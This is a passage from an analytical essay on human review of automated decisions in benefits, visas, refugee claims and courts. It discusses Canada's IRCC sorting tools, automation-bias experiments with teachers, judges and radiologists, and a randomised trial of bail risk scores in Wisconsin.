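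Cohen and colleagues object to automatic review because it loses much of the saving from automation. But they assume that a human checks every decision, whereas the routing rule already exempts 6,900 of the city's 10,000 files from review. The value of automatically reviewing the other 3,100 depends on whether wrongly refused people appeal more often than rightly refused ones.

Suppose that half of the 700 wrongly refused claimants appeal, but only a tenth of the 2,400 rightly refused ones. An official who errs independently 15% of the time then reviews 590 files, corrects about 300 mistakes and makes 36 new ones. About 400 wrongful refusals and 636 wrongful grants remain. The total is slightly lower than under automatic review, and the official reviews less than a fifth as many files, but nearly four times as many deserving claimants go without their benefit. If both groups appealed at the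 same rate, the official would correct only about 113 mistakes in 590 files.

Cohen and colleagues recognise that the people who appeal may be those with the most resources. They suggest free "appeal assistants", modelled on public defenders, and a payment to people who win. They also consider fees, penalties for frivolous appeals, and letting reviewers choose which appeals to hear. These restrictions might suit disputes between companies better than benefit claims.

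Cohen and colleagues also suggest that reviewers overturn an algorithm's decision only for "clear error" where the algorithm is probably more accurate than a human, as it may be at spotting a suspicious area on an X-ray. American appeal courts apply this standard to some questions and consider others afresh. The suggestion conflicts with blind review, because a reviewer who hasn't seen the algorithm's decision can't defer to it and must decide afresh.

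### Canada's visa system

Canada has applied a version of the routing rule to visas since 2018. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) started with online visitor visa applications from China and India and added all other countries in January 2022. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for its minister, describes models that sort applications and automatically approve eligibility in straightforward cases. An officer then checks admissibility, which includes security and criminal records, and makes the final decision. If the model doesn't approve eligibility, an officer assesses that as well. None of the department's automated systems can refuse an application or recommend refusal.

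The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists much the same arrangement for visitors extending their stay, for spouses and partners, and for several kinds of work permit. Only the electronic travel authorization and a temporary scheme for Ukrainians let software issue the final approval by itself. The European Union plans a similar system for visitors who don't need a visa. Frontex, the EU's border agency, expects it to approve about 97% of applications automatically within minutes. According to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*, the European Commission has postponed the launch without setting a new date.

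In most of the Canadian programmes, the algorithm either approves eligibility or leaves the question to an officer, so the officer has no algorithmic refusal to defer to. An officer who knows how the system works can still treat the lack of an approval as a warning, but IRCC trains officers that it is not a reason to refuse.

The department has described its precautions in more detail for work permits. Federal agencies must complete a questionnaire about the risks of their automated systems, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers two tools for applicants already in Canada. Both tools apply rules written by staff and do not use machine learning. According to the user manual for officers, the tools sort applications into administrative groups that give no guidance on risk. Yet officers also receive a spreadsheet showing the sorting result for every application, which seems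 odd if the result should not influence them.

The department also checks whether officers would approve the same applications as the tools. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that some automatic approvals of visitor visas are redirected to full human review, but doesn't give the percentage. If officers can't tell these files from the rest, the files also work as decoy cases. Both checks look for wrongful grants, so neither would show whether officers refuse too many of the applications that the model left for them to decide.

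IRCC also uses machine learning to look for patterns in confirmed fraud and pick out new applications for verification. The department does not pass the output directly to the officers who decide applications, and a two-step human check is supposed to prevent refusals based on a flag alone.

The department reports that officers can assess the eligibility of simple visitor visa files 87% faster with the system, though this is only one stage of processing. In *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence*, federal auditors found that IRCC had not monitored whether its automated eligibility tool reduced overall processing times for permanent residence.

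### Sorting that applicants cannot see

In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the official account of the visitor visa system with what applicants write about it. They read the department's impact assessment and a review by the National Research Council, a federal research body, and collected about 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration.

The system uses decision trees, which classify an application through a sequence of simple tests. The council recommended experimenting with more complex models, but IRCC kept the trees because they are easier to explain. According to the impact assessment, officers won't know the rules or receive the system's analysis. Applicants on Reddit, however, were guessing how much money they needed in the bank and whether an American visa would speed things up. One, whose friend had been refused on financial grounds,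 asked whether C$1,500 was too little for a four-hour layover.

Das and colleagues call this an *epistemic asymmetry*, meaning that auditors can interpret the system but applicants can't. They find a second asymmetry in how applicants' nationality and location affect their experience of the process, and a third in the burden of waiting. Routine applicants, who had the least to worry about, get the fastest service. The assessment rates the system's effect on applicants' rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", while people on Reddit describe parents who may miss a birth and job offers that won't stay open.

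The Reddit posts are good evidence of what applicants don't know, but they can't show that sorting changes decisions. Only about 5% of the posts fell into groups specific to visitor visas. People who have been refused or face a long wait are probably more likely to post, and many of their complaints would apply equally to a department that used no software.

In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the lawyer Yameena Ansari notes that applicants have no formal way to challenge the category the system assigned them, and that the records they can obtain do not plainly state whether automated sorting played a role. Another lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary residence application, and argues that they look for reasons to refuse a file once it is flagged as high-risk.

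Two minutes would leave little time for the individual assessment that the department promises. The claim about flags is less certain. Ziaie Moayyed has seen risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases, which could mean that officers rarely see flags or that they rarely write them down. IRCC replies that its tools don't make or alter decisions, and that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. Nobody has published a comparison of refusal rates for similar applications that the system sorted differently, which would settle the matter.

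Britain's Home Office defended its own visa sorting tool in similar terms, describing it as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", according to *When is a decision automated*. The department agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear a challenge, and the full details of the algorithm remain unknown.

In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) explain why this defence may not be enough. An automated step early in a process can rule out outcomes even when a human makes the final decision. If the system sends a complicated application to an officer who has only two minutes for it, the sorting makes a refusal more likely, even though the officer decides. Binns and Veale worry that data protection law will overlook these earlier steps because it concentrates on the final one.

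### Refugee claims decided on paper

Canada's refugee tribunal follows a similar principle without relying on an algorithm to decide. The Immigration and Refugee Board (IRB) can accept a claim on the papers alone, but if a member has doubts, the claim goes to a hearing. The paper review can therefore only help the claimant, because a refusal requires a hearing.

IRB's *Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration (CIMM)* (2026), a briefing for parliament, explains which claims qualify for this "file review". Members must have accepted at least 80% of claims from that country or of that type at regular hearings, reliable documents must establish the claimant's identity, and the case must not raise complex issues. The government gets at least 22 days' notice and can force a hearing by intervening. In 2025 the board selected about 29,300 claims for file review. Members accepted some 11,900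 without a hearing, or 15% of all the claims the board finalised that year, while 60% of those selected went to hearings. Some of those hearings presumably followed a government intervention, but the 60% figure suggests that members didn't treat selection as an instruction to accept.

Yousif (2026), a former member of the board, argues in *Accepting Asylum Claims Without a Hearing* that the board should abandon the policy because only questioning can expose a forged document or an invented story. Until November 2020 the board published its list of eligible countries and claim types, so fraudsters could see what kind of story would get the least scrutiny. The countries with the highest acceptance rates are often among the most dangerous, so the policy relaxes questioning where the security risk may be greatest. Yousif also doubts that the board has the legal power to exempt whole categories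 of claims when the statute permits exceptions case by case.

The board answers that officials interview every adult claimant and take biometric data before a claim reaches it, and that nobody gets file review until security screening is complete. This weakens Yousif's statement that a claimant can win "without being asked a single question". But the first interview deals with identity and eligibility, and the claimant's account of persecution may never be tested.

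The board counts only regular hearings when it calculates a country's acceptance rate for the country list. Once the clearest claims have been accepted on paper, a larger share of the claims left for hearings should be doubtful, which would tend to lower the rate and push the country off the list. Yousif calls the list circular, arguing that accepting claims on paper keeps a country's rate high and so keeps it on the list, but that would be true only if the rate included paper decisions.

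Yousif also points out that the backlog grew from 17,537 claims in 2016 to almost 296,000 in September 2025. But new claims rose to about 190,000 in 2024, and he concedes that the data can't show whether file review affected the backlog. Without file review, the board would have needed to hold another 45,500 hearings since 2019, so the backlog would probably be even larger.

Canada has since moved in the opposite direction for some claimants. In March 2026 a new law excluded people who claim more than a year after first entering the country from the board's procedure. An immigration officer now assesses their risk, typically on paper, and can refuse them without a hearing. They have no appeal on the merits and no automatic protection from removal while a court reviews the refusal. In *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar*, Rehaag (2026) used AI tools with human checks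 to study nearly 29,000 published decisions. About one claimant in nine had waited more than a year, and claims based on gender or sexual orientation were overrepresented among these late claims. Appeal bodies and courts were also more likely to overturn the refusal of a late claim if it was based on gender or sexual orientation. Published decisions may not represent all decisions, but the pattern suggests that the new law allows people to be refused on paper in a group where refusals have been unusually error-prone.

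### Grants that nobody checks

Yousif's complaint about fraud also applies to an algorithm that can only approve. If people learn which claims it grants, they can tailor their applications to match, and no reviewer will see those applications. IRCC keeps its rules secret for this reason, which leaves honest applicants guessing about them on Reddit.

A city can check its grants without reviewing them all. In the housing example, 600 of the 6,900 grants (about 8.7%) are wrong. If officials examined 300 randomly chosen grants, they would find about 26 mistakes and could estimate the overall error rate to within roughly three percentage points. They would miss most individual errors, but they would learn whether the problem was growing and which kinds of claim the program got wrong.

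Checks can also come before or after the decision. IRCC's *Canada modernizes the asylum system to support timely decisions* (2026) describes new rules under which officials must finish security and integrity reviews before a claim goes to the refugee board. The government can later ask the board to withdraw protection that someone obtained through misrepresentation. A housing office could likewise recover a mistaken payment, but a demand for repayment is an adverse outcome too, and the claimant may have spent the money in good faith, so a human should review the demand.

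### Shrinking the queue

Because the routing rule sends only refusals to review, a city short of officials could reduce its workload by raising the threshold for refusal. Suppose that the program then refuses 5% of deserving claimants and 60% of undeserving ones. The review queue falls from 3,100 files to 2,150. If the same official reviews them and makes errors independently of the program's, only about 50 wrongful refusals remain, but wrongful grants, which no claimant has reason to complain about, rise from 960 to 1,470.

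Yousif suspects that a similar incentive influenced the refugee board. A member can announce an acceptance at the end of a hearing, while a refusal needs careful written reasons and will probably be appealed. In 2017 the board had reason to fear that the government would dissolve its refugee division, and it greatly increased its output over the next two years. But his own figures fit the theory poorly. The acceptance rate fell from 68.5% in 2017 to 62.8% in 2018 and did not rise sharply until 2023.

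An agency can also avoid reviews without changing the threshold. It might grant a claimant €250 a month instead of the €400 due, or keep asking for documents and never refuse the claim. The routing rule should therefore treat an outcome as adverse if the person gets less than they asked for or gets no decision by a deadline. Someone who doesn't pay for the reviewers should set the threshold, and the city should publish every change to it.

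### Who gets human attention

Binns and Veale also warn that a process can have enough human involvement overall and still leave some people with none. Under the routing rule, the people left out are those the algorithm favours. If the program refuses claimants with irregular earnings more often than claimants with a steady salary, officials will review a larger share of the claims from people with irregular earnings.

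Suppose a city's algorithm wrongly refuses 20% of deserving claimants with irregular earnings and 5% of deserving claimants with a salary. A reviewer who errs independently 15% of the time in both groups cuts these rates to 3% and 0.75%. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to about two, but irregular earners are still four times as likely to be wrongly refused, and more of them have had to wait for an official. If the officials also distrust irregular earners, the extra review could burden them instead of protecting them. The city should publish waiting times and results for each group, including how often reviewers change the first decision.

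Under this routing rule, only favourable decisions remain solely automated, which raises a legal question. Hildebrandt explains in a Jotwell review of Binns and Veale's article that it is unclear whether a decision's significance under EU law depends on the effects it could have had or only on those it did have. If potential effects count, a claimant who received an automatic grant was also subject to a significant automated decision, because the program could have refused. If only actual effects count, someone who got everything they asked for may have little to object to.

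### When someone else bears the cost

The public pays for additional wrongful grants of benefits, but in a lawsuit the other party bears the loss. Suppose an algorithm decides eviction cases and a judge reviews every decision against a tenant. If the error rates are the same as before and the mistakes are independent, landlords who deserve to win would lose 20% of the time before review and 32% after. A legislature might accept that increase to protect people's homes, but it would be hard to justify in an invoice dispute between two small businesses.

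Letting the losing party request a review treats both sides equally, but it brings back the problem of people who never ask. A court could review every debt judgment against a debtor who has not responded, and review other decisions only on request. This would direct judges' time to cases in which nobody has yet presented the debtor's side.

Bail and parole put third parties at risk. If the figures from the housing example roughly applied to bail, review would spare 595 defendants a needless detention but release 360 more who go on to miss court or commit an offence. The victims of those offences would have had no say in this trade-off. Whether it is acceptable depends on what the 360 do, which the table doesn't show because it counts a missed court date and a serious assault as one error each.

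There is still a good reason to have a judge review every detention. The public can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but cannot identify which detained defendants would have committed none. Public pressure therefore favours detention, and mandatory review ensures that at least one judge has considered each detained person's case. For the most serious charges, the legislature could require a judge to review releases as well. A judge would then decide all of those cases, and the algorithm would save time only on the less serious ones.

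## How reviewers respond when they see the algorithm's answer

If the official in the housing example knew that the program had refused the claim, she would probably repeat some of its mistakes as well as making her own, because people tend to shift their judgment towards an answer they have seen. Researchers have measured the size of this shift and whether it is larger when the answer comes from a machine.

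### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

The clearest recent evidence comes from Greek schools. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 working teachers to mark a student's exercise that already carried a mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. The existing mark was three points too low in the harsh version, where four answers were correct and the exercise deserved 8, and three points too high in the lenient version, where only one was correct and it deserved 2. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the mark came from either a human colleague or an AI grading system. The exercise and the mark were the same under both labels, so only the label or chance could explain a difference between the two groups.

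The outcome was the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one, so it would be three points if the teacher kept the 5 and zero if the teacher fully corrected it.

| Average distance from the fair mark | "A colleague gave this mark" | "An AI gave this mark" |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh error (fair mark 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Lenient error (fair mark 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the error was harsh, teachers' final marks were further from the fair mark if they thought an AI had made the error. The averages differ by 0.2 points, or 14%. The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the teachers' subject, county, age and experience, and estimates a difference of 0.3 points. The margin of error runs from 0.1 to 0.5, so both figures are plausible. When the error was lenient, the label made no detectable difference. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect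 as large as the one for harsh errors, but a combined analysis confirms that the AI label discouraged correction more when the error was harsh. This counts against a rule that sends only refusals to a human, because a wrongful refusal is a harsh error.

Still, whether the suggested mark was attributed to a colleague or an AI explains only a small part of the error that remained. Among teachers who had the checklist, the average distance from the fair mark was 46% of the original error when the overly harsh mark was attributed to a colleague, and 53% when it was attributed to an AI. No group marked the exercise without seeing a suggested mark, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the suggested 5 from that of the teachers' own marking habits.

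The AI label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, and no detectable effect among the others. The ranges for some of these groups overlap, so they may not really differ. But the results do not support the hope that people who are comfortable with AI will be better at catching its mistakes. These teachers were also slightly reluctant to let AI grade, with an average willingness of −1 on a scale from −5 to +5. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is too broad, since the teachers deferred more to the AI only when it was harsh.

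The experiment's findings apply only partly to courts and benefits offices. Each teacher marked one exercise in an online survey, and the researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed response. An official's decision can determine whether someone can pay the rent, and she may have to give reasons that a tribunal will read, which should make her more careful. But her file doesn't come with a checklist of correct answers. A mark can also move partway, from 5 to 6.5, whereas a claimant either gets the benefit or doesn't. So the experiment makes it plausible that officials will miss visible errors, and miss more of them when a machine was too harsh, but it can't show how often this would happen in legal decisions.

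### What following the algorithm costs

Suppose that the housing official sees the program's refusals and adopts a hypothetical 60% of them without forming her own view. She decides the rest herself and errs in 15% of them, as before. Of the 700 wrongly refused claimants, 420 lose because she adopts the refusal and another 42 because of her own mistakes. That leaves 462 wrongful refusals, compared with 105 when she decides every case independently.

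| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 700 | 600 | 1,300 |
| Official follows 60% of refusals | 462 | 744 | 1,206 |
| Official decides independently | 105 | 960 | 1,065 |

Most of the program's refusals are right, so by following it she wrongly grants 144 of the claims she reviews instead of 360. But the total number of errors rises, and this harms the people the review was supposed to protect.

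Whether the official should give weight to the program's answer depends on how accurate the program is. The program refused all of these claims, but when she decides independently, 62% of her grants are right, so the refusal gives her no good reason to change her mind. With the more accurate program from the previous section, only 25% of her grants would be right. An official who thinks the two kinds of error are equally bad should then follow the program, at least when she has no special evidence such as the employer's letter.

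Seeing the refusals could also reduce her total errors if she could tell which ones to doubt. If she adopted 80% of the correct refusals but only 40% of the wrong ones, she would make 1,015 errors, fewer than under independent review. But 343 deserving claimants would still be left without their benefit, over three times as many as when she decides independently. An experiment that reports only how often people follow an algorithm is therefore not enough for a city to judge whether the advice helps them, because that also depends on whether they follow it less when it is wrong.

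### Checking less and adjusting too little

The official may follow the program because she stops checking the evidence. She sees "refused", finds the large March deposit that seems to justify it, and never opens the employer's letter. Early research on automation bias, including work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), studied this sort of behaviour in settings such as aviation. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) find two explanations in that literature: a belief that machines are superior and a reluctance to do hard mental work.

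A newer experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), measured effort directly. People checking facts online with the help of AI predictions put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high. That is sensible if high-confidence predictions are nearly always right. But it would do serious harm to the man with the redundancy payment, because a program that can't read letters may assign high confidence to the prediction that a large deposit is income.

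A reviewer who reads the whole file can still be influenced by the algorithm's answer. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, which means starting from a number and adjusting too little. In an online experiment using COMPAS risk scores, paid participants read profiles of 40 real defendants from Florida and rated each one's risk. The researchers had lowered the scores for one group and raised them for the other, by up to three points in each case. Participants who saw the lowered scores gave an average rating of 3.9, while those who saw the raised scores rated the same defendants 6.0 on average.

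A companion experiment used the real COMPAS scores, which predicted reoffending correctly for 65% of the defendants. People who didn't see the scores were right 54% of the time and people who did were right 51% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. Participants could apparently be swayed by a wrong score, but seeing scores that were more accurate than their own predictions didn't make them more accurate.

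These were members of the public, but legal training offers little protection against an irrelevant number. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number gave an average of eight months, compared with five for those who rolled a low number. Anchoring matters most when the algorithm's answer is a quantity, such as a sentence, a monthly instalment or a risk score. A bare "refused" gives the official no number to adjust from, but she may still treat it as the default and ask whether the file justifies departing from it.

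### Blame and stereotypes

Responsibility gives an official another reason to agree with the program. She can think of a refusal she confirms as the program's decision, but if she overrides it and the claimant turns out to have hidden a salary, the mistake is attributed to her. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite earlier work describing automation as a "moral buffer" that weakens people's sense of responsibility for the result.

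The evidence for this is weaker than for anchoring. After the teachers had given their marks, Goulas and colleagues asked them how they saw the original grader. In the harsh version, perceived responsibility statistically accounted for 47% of the AI label's effect and perceived ability for 73%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. The teachers may also have adjusted their opinions of the grader to justify the marks they had already given. The explanation based on ability is also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both versions. A better test would vary who is held responsible for a mistake and then see whether people override more. The researchers suggest a similar test.

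In selective adherence, the reviewer follows the algorithm for some people and checks it for others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for both selective adherence and automation bias in three Dutch experiments. In the first, 605 members of the public received a prediction that other evidence contradicted. They were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. The second, with 904 people, repeated this result and varied the ethnic background of the person under assessment. Participants followed the prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert.

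The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither effect. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities relied on an algorithm that used nationality as a predictor. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That may well be right, but the earlier participants were members of the public, so the different result could also be due to the civil servants' job. Selective adherence appeared in one of the two studies that tested for it.

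An overall override rate would hide whether an official defers to the program more often for some groups than for others. Suppose half of the 700 wrongly refused claimants are young men and half are pensioners, and the official adopts the program's refusals for 80% of the young men and 40% of the pensioners. She still leaves 462 wrongful refusals in total. But 83% of the wrongly refused young men stay refused, compared with 49% of the pensioners, even if the program itself treated both groups equally.

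### People who give algorithms too little weight

Other experiments suggest that people rely on algorithms too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, which did not improve their performance on average. Information about the patient that the AI lacked did improve it. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both may be based on the same shadow on the X-ray. A housing official makes the same mistake if she takes the program's refusal as confirmation of her own view when both are based only on the March deposit.

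Two earlier experiments on criminal risk also found modest effects. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), studied how machine advice changes people's bail decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. This figure probably understates the advice's influence, because someone who already agrees with the advice has nothing to change. Green and Chen (2019) found that people predicted more accurately with algorithmic recommendations than without them, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The recommendations reduced false alarms for both black and white defendants but had racially unequal effects among high-risk defendants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider this pattern consistent with selective adherence.

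Jurors may not care much whether a judgment comes from an AI or a human. In two sentencing experiments by Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), participants showed no preference for deferring to either AI or human judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who also reviewed data from real courts, see no sign in that data that judges rely too heavily on risk scores.

Some of the disagreement arises because the experiments compared different things. The Greek and Dutch researchers compared an answer from a machine with the same answer from a human. The radiology researchers compared the weight people gave an answer with the weight it deserved. Neither comparison directly settles whether a city should hide the program's refusals from reviewers, which depends on how well reviewers decide with and without the answer. The COMPAS experiment with real scores made that comparison and found no significant difference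 in accuracy, while Green and Chen found that advice helped. Both studies used algorithms that were more accurate than their participants.

People can also undervalue a program and still accept its mistakes. A radiologist might overconfidently reject good advice on easy scans, then accept bad advice on a confusing one. The radiologist's average reliance on the program would look low, but that would not protect the patient with the confusing scan. A reviewer of refusals exists to help claimants who, like that patient, are affected by the program's mistakes, so the average accuracy reported in most of these experiments is a poor guide to how well the review works for them.

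### Working from a draft

A language model can give a judge a whole draft with reasons, not just a score or a refusal, and the reviewer then has to find a flaw in an argument that may read well. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told Wu (2026) of the Washington Post that he has AI prepare timelines of cases, and that in an area of law he knows well he sometimes has it draft the ruling after he has made up his mind. Deciding first keeps the draft from influencing the result, though it may still influence the reasons he gives. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes another federal judge's explanation that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an order, and that the court issued this early draft by mistake before the usual review. That was a failure of office procedure, so it doesn't show how well judges check the drafts they do read.

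The largest experiment with judges, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), took place in Pakistan. The researchers built JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first group got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The third got only the general course. Districts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. The appeal rate fell slightly. The quality of the judges' writing, as rated by a language model that experts had validated, rose slightly if it changed at all.

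These results count against the fear that giving judges AI will quickly ruin their work. But appeals are an indirect measure of correctness, since a party who can't afford to appeal will leave a wrong judgment standing. The judges used JudgeGPT mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting, and it made no first decision for them to approve. To test whether judges catch a machine's mistakes, researchers would have to know which of its answers were wrong. The legal experiments in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* come closer to such a test because they included wrong AI assessments.

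Experiments with law students found both benefits and risks. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) found that AI tools did especially well at tasks such as drafting persuasive letters and analysing complaints. One of the tools was o1-preview, which newer models have long since overtaken. In a later trial with about 100 students, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, students who used AI to synthesise legal materials did 50–70% better than those who didn't. The students who had used AI also did better at the next task, which everyone completed without it.

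In the final stage of the Minnesota trial, every student used AI to revise a memo. Students with weak drafts often improved, while some with strong drafts ended up with worse ones. The summary suggests that AI had replaced careful thinking in these cases. Luck could also explain part of the pattern, because drafts that scored high partly by luck tend to score lower the second time, however they are revised, and unlucky drafts tend to score higher. This stage had no group that revised without AI, so it is hard to know how much of the decline AI caused. If the finding holds up, it should worry offices with good reviewers, because a mediocre draft could lower the quality of their work the most.

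A University of Wollongong study, reported in Law Society Journal's *The siren's song of GenAI*, describes "verification drift", in which people start out careful but gradually come to trust polished AI answers. Checking an answer properly is tiring and can take more time than the AI saved. The housing official might open every letter in her first week with a new program but stop by the third month, after dozens of refusals have turned out to be right.

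### Warning the reviewer

The easiest remedy is to tell reviewers that the algorithm makes mistakes. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing only if written warnings accompanied them. One warning is that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested whether such warnings work. According to Max Planck Law's summary, they gave 878 Americans with jury experience machine advice about fifty past cases, for which the researchers knew who had later reoffended.

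The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and how confident they felt. They didn't change participants' bail decisions or help them identify the defendants who reoffended. Simpler wording made essentially no difference, nor did adding that the machine's predictions were not very accurate. In the COMPAS experiment with real scores, a warning about racial bias had no significant effect on accuracy. Judges might respond differently from lay people, but judges who see the same warning in every file have probably stopped reading it.

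Even a reviewer who heeded such a warning couldn't use it to identify the cases in which the machine is wrong. If the housing official reacted by adopting 40% of the refusals instead of 60%, she would correct 357 wrongful refusals instead of 238, but wrongly grant 216 claims instead of 144. More claimants would get the benefit they deserve, but she would be no better at telling a good refusal from a bad one. A more useful warning would name a specific weakness and appear only on the files it affects. For example, files that contain letters could carry a warning that the program doesn't read them.

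### Explaining the algorithm's answer

Unlike a general warning, an explanation could in principle help the reviewer find the mistake in a particular case, but the evidence from medicine is discouraging. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnoses with AI advice. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. The explanations seem to have made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was correct.

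With effects of that size, explanations improve average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 52% of the time. Most AI systems in use will be more accurate than that, so an agency that measured only overall accuracy would consider explanations a success. If the same effects applied to the housing office, which is a large assumption, explanations would prevent about 103 wrongful grants among the 2,400 people whom the program correctly refused. Total errors would fall, but about 32 more of the 700 wrongly refused claimants, whom the review exists to help, would be left without their benefit.

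The kind of explanation probably matters. "This claimant's income is above the limit" sounds authoritative and gives the official little to check. "The program counted a deposit of 14 March as regular income" points her to the entry in the bank statement, which might remind her of the employer's letter. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, registered a further trial to test whether explanations and information about context help teachers tell good AI advice from bad. That is the right outcome to measure, because an explanation that makes teachers follow all advice more often would repeat the problem Khanna and colleagues found.

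### Training the reviewer

Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the Greek experiment, told Monash University that people need to see specifically how and when their own judgment is likely to go wrong. Her team is developing a training programme for teachers based on that idea. This is a reasonable response to the failure of general warnings, but there are no results yet showing that it works.

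The Pakistani trial does show that training can change behaviour. Judges who learned how to use JudgeGPT used it about four times as much as judges who had the same tool but took only the general course. They also asked it fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers are hard work to check, and more often had it summarise or improve a text. Mehmood and colleagues didn't test whether the training made judges better at spotting a wrong answer. But steering people towards tasks whose results they can check may be easier than teaching them to resist a persuasive mistake.

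A housing office could try the same approach. Its officials might let an AI tool total the deposits in a year of bank statements, a figure they can check against the originals, but not ask it whether the claimant qualifies. Even a factual summary can steer a decision by leaving something out. If the tool listed the March deposit but not the letter that explained it, an official who relied on the summary would refuse the claim without having seen the program's decision.

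## What judges have done with risk scores in real courts

In most of the experiments on algorithmic advice, nobody's freedom or income depended on the answers. American courts have used risk scores for more than twenty years, so researchers can also study judges whose decisions send people to jail.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) predicts how an arrested person will behave if a judge releases them before trial. It uses nine factors, including age and past convictions, but not race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A second formula combines these with the county's policies to recommend conditions of release. The recommendation therefore reflects both a prediction and a view about how much risk to tolerate.

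*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial of the PSA that ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff calculated the scores in every case, but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors couldn't influence the numbering. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the arrested person's job, family and ties to the area.

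The judge, who in this county is a court commissioner, chose between a signature bond and cash bail. A signature bond is a promise to return to court. Cash bail is money the person has to deposit before going free, and it is the adverse outcome here, although some people can pay it and avoid jail.

The first results cover 1,891 cases. The judge gave signature bonds to 705 people in cases with the printout and 705 in cases without it. The two groups were almost equal in size, so the printout appears not to have changed how often the judge gave signature bonds. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares each decision in the same cases with the algorithm's recommendation, including recommendations the judge never saw.

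| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Signature bond when the algorithm recommended cash bail | 57% (195 of 344) | 48% (162 of 335) |
| Cash bail when the algorithm recommended a signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |

The printout moved decisions towards the recommendation in both directions, and the changes cancelled out in the total.

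When the judge hadn't seen the algorithm's recommendation, the judge's decision still matched it 70% of the time, because both were responding to much the same facts. An agreement rate alone is therefore almost no evidence of deference. The effect of seeing the recommendation is the difference in agreement between cases in which the judge saw it and cases in which the judge didn't. That difference is 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 1.7 to 9.5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who received the recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but in these figures that is the rate for cases in which the judge didn't see it.

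The same officials decided cases with and without the printout, so they might have learned the algorithm's patterns and applied them in cases without it, which would make its influence look smaller. Imai and colleagues report evidence that the printout in one case did not affect decisions in others, but a gradual change in a judge's habits would be harder to detect. They also found tentative signs that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as risky, though only 400 of the cases involved women.

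### Counting mistakes when some outcomes are hidden

A judge here can err by releasing someone who then misbehaves or by imposing cash bail unnecessarily. As with detention, the records show only the first kind of error. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, and it prevents them from calculating a simple error rate for judges.

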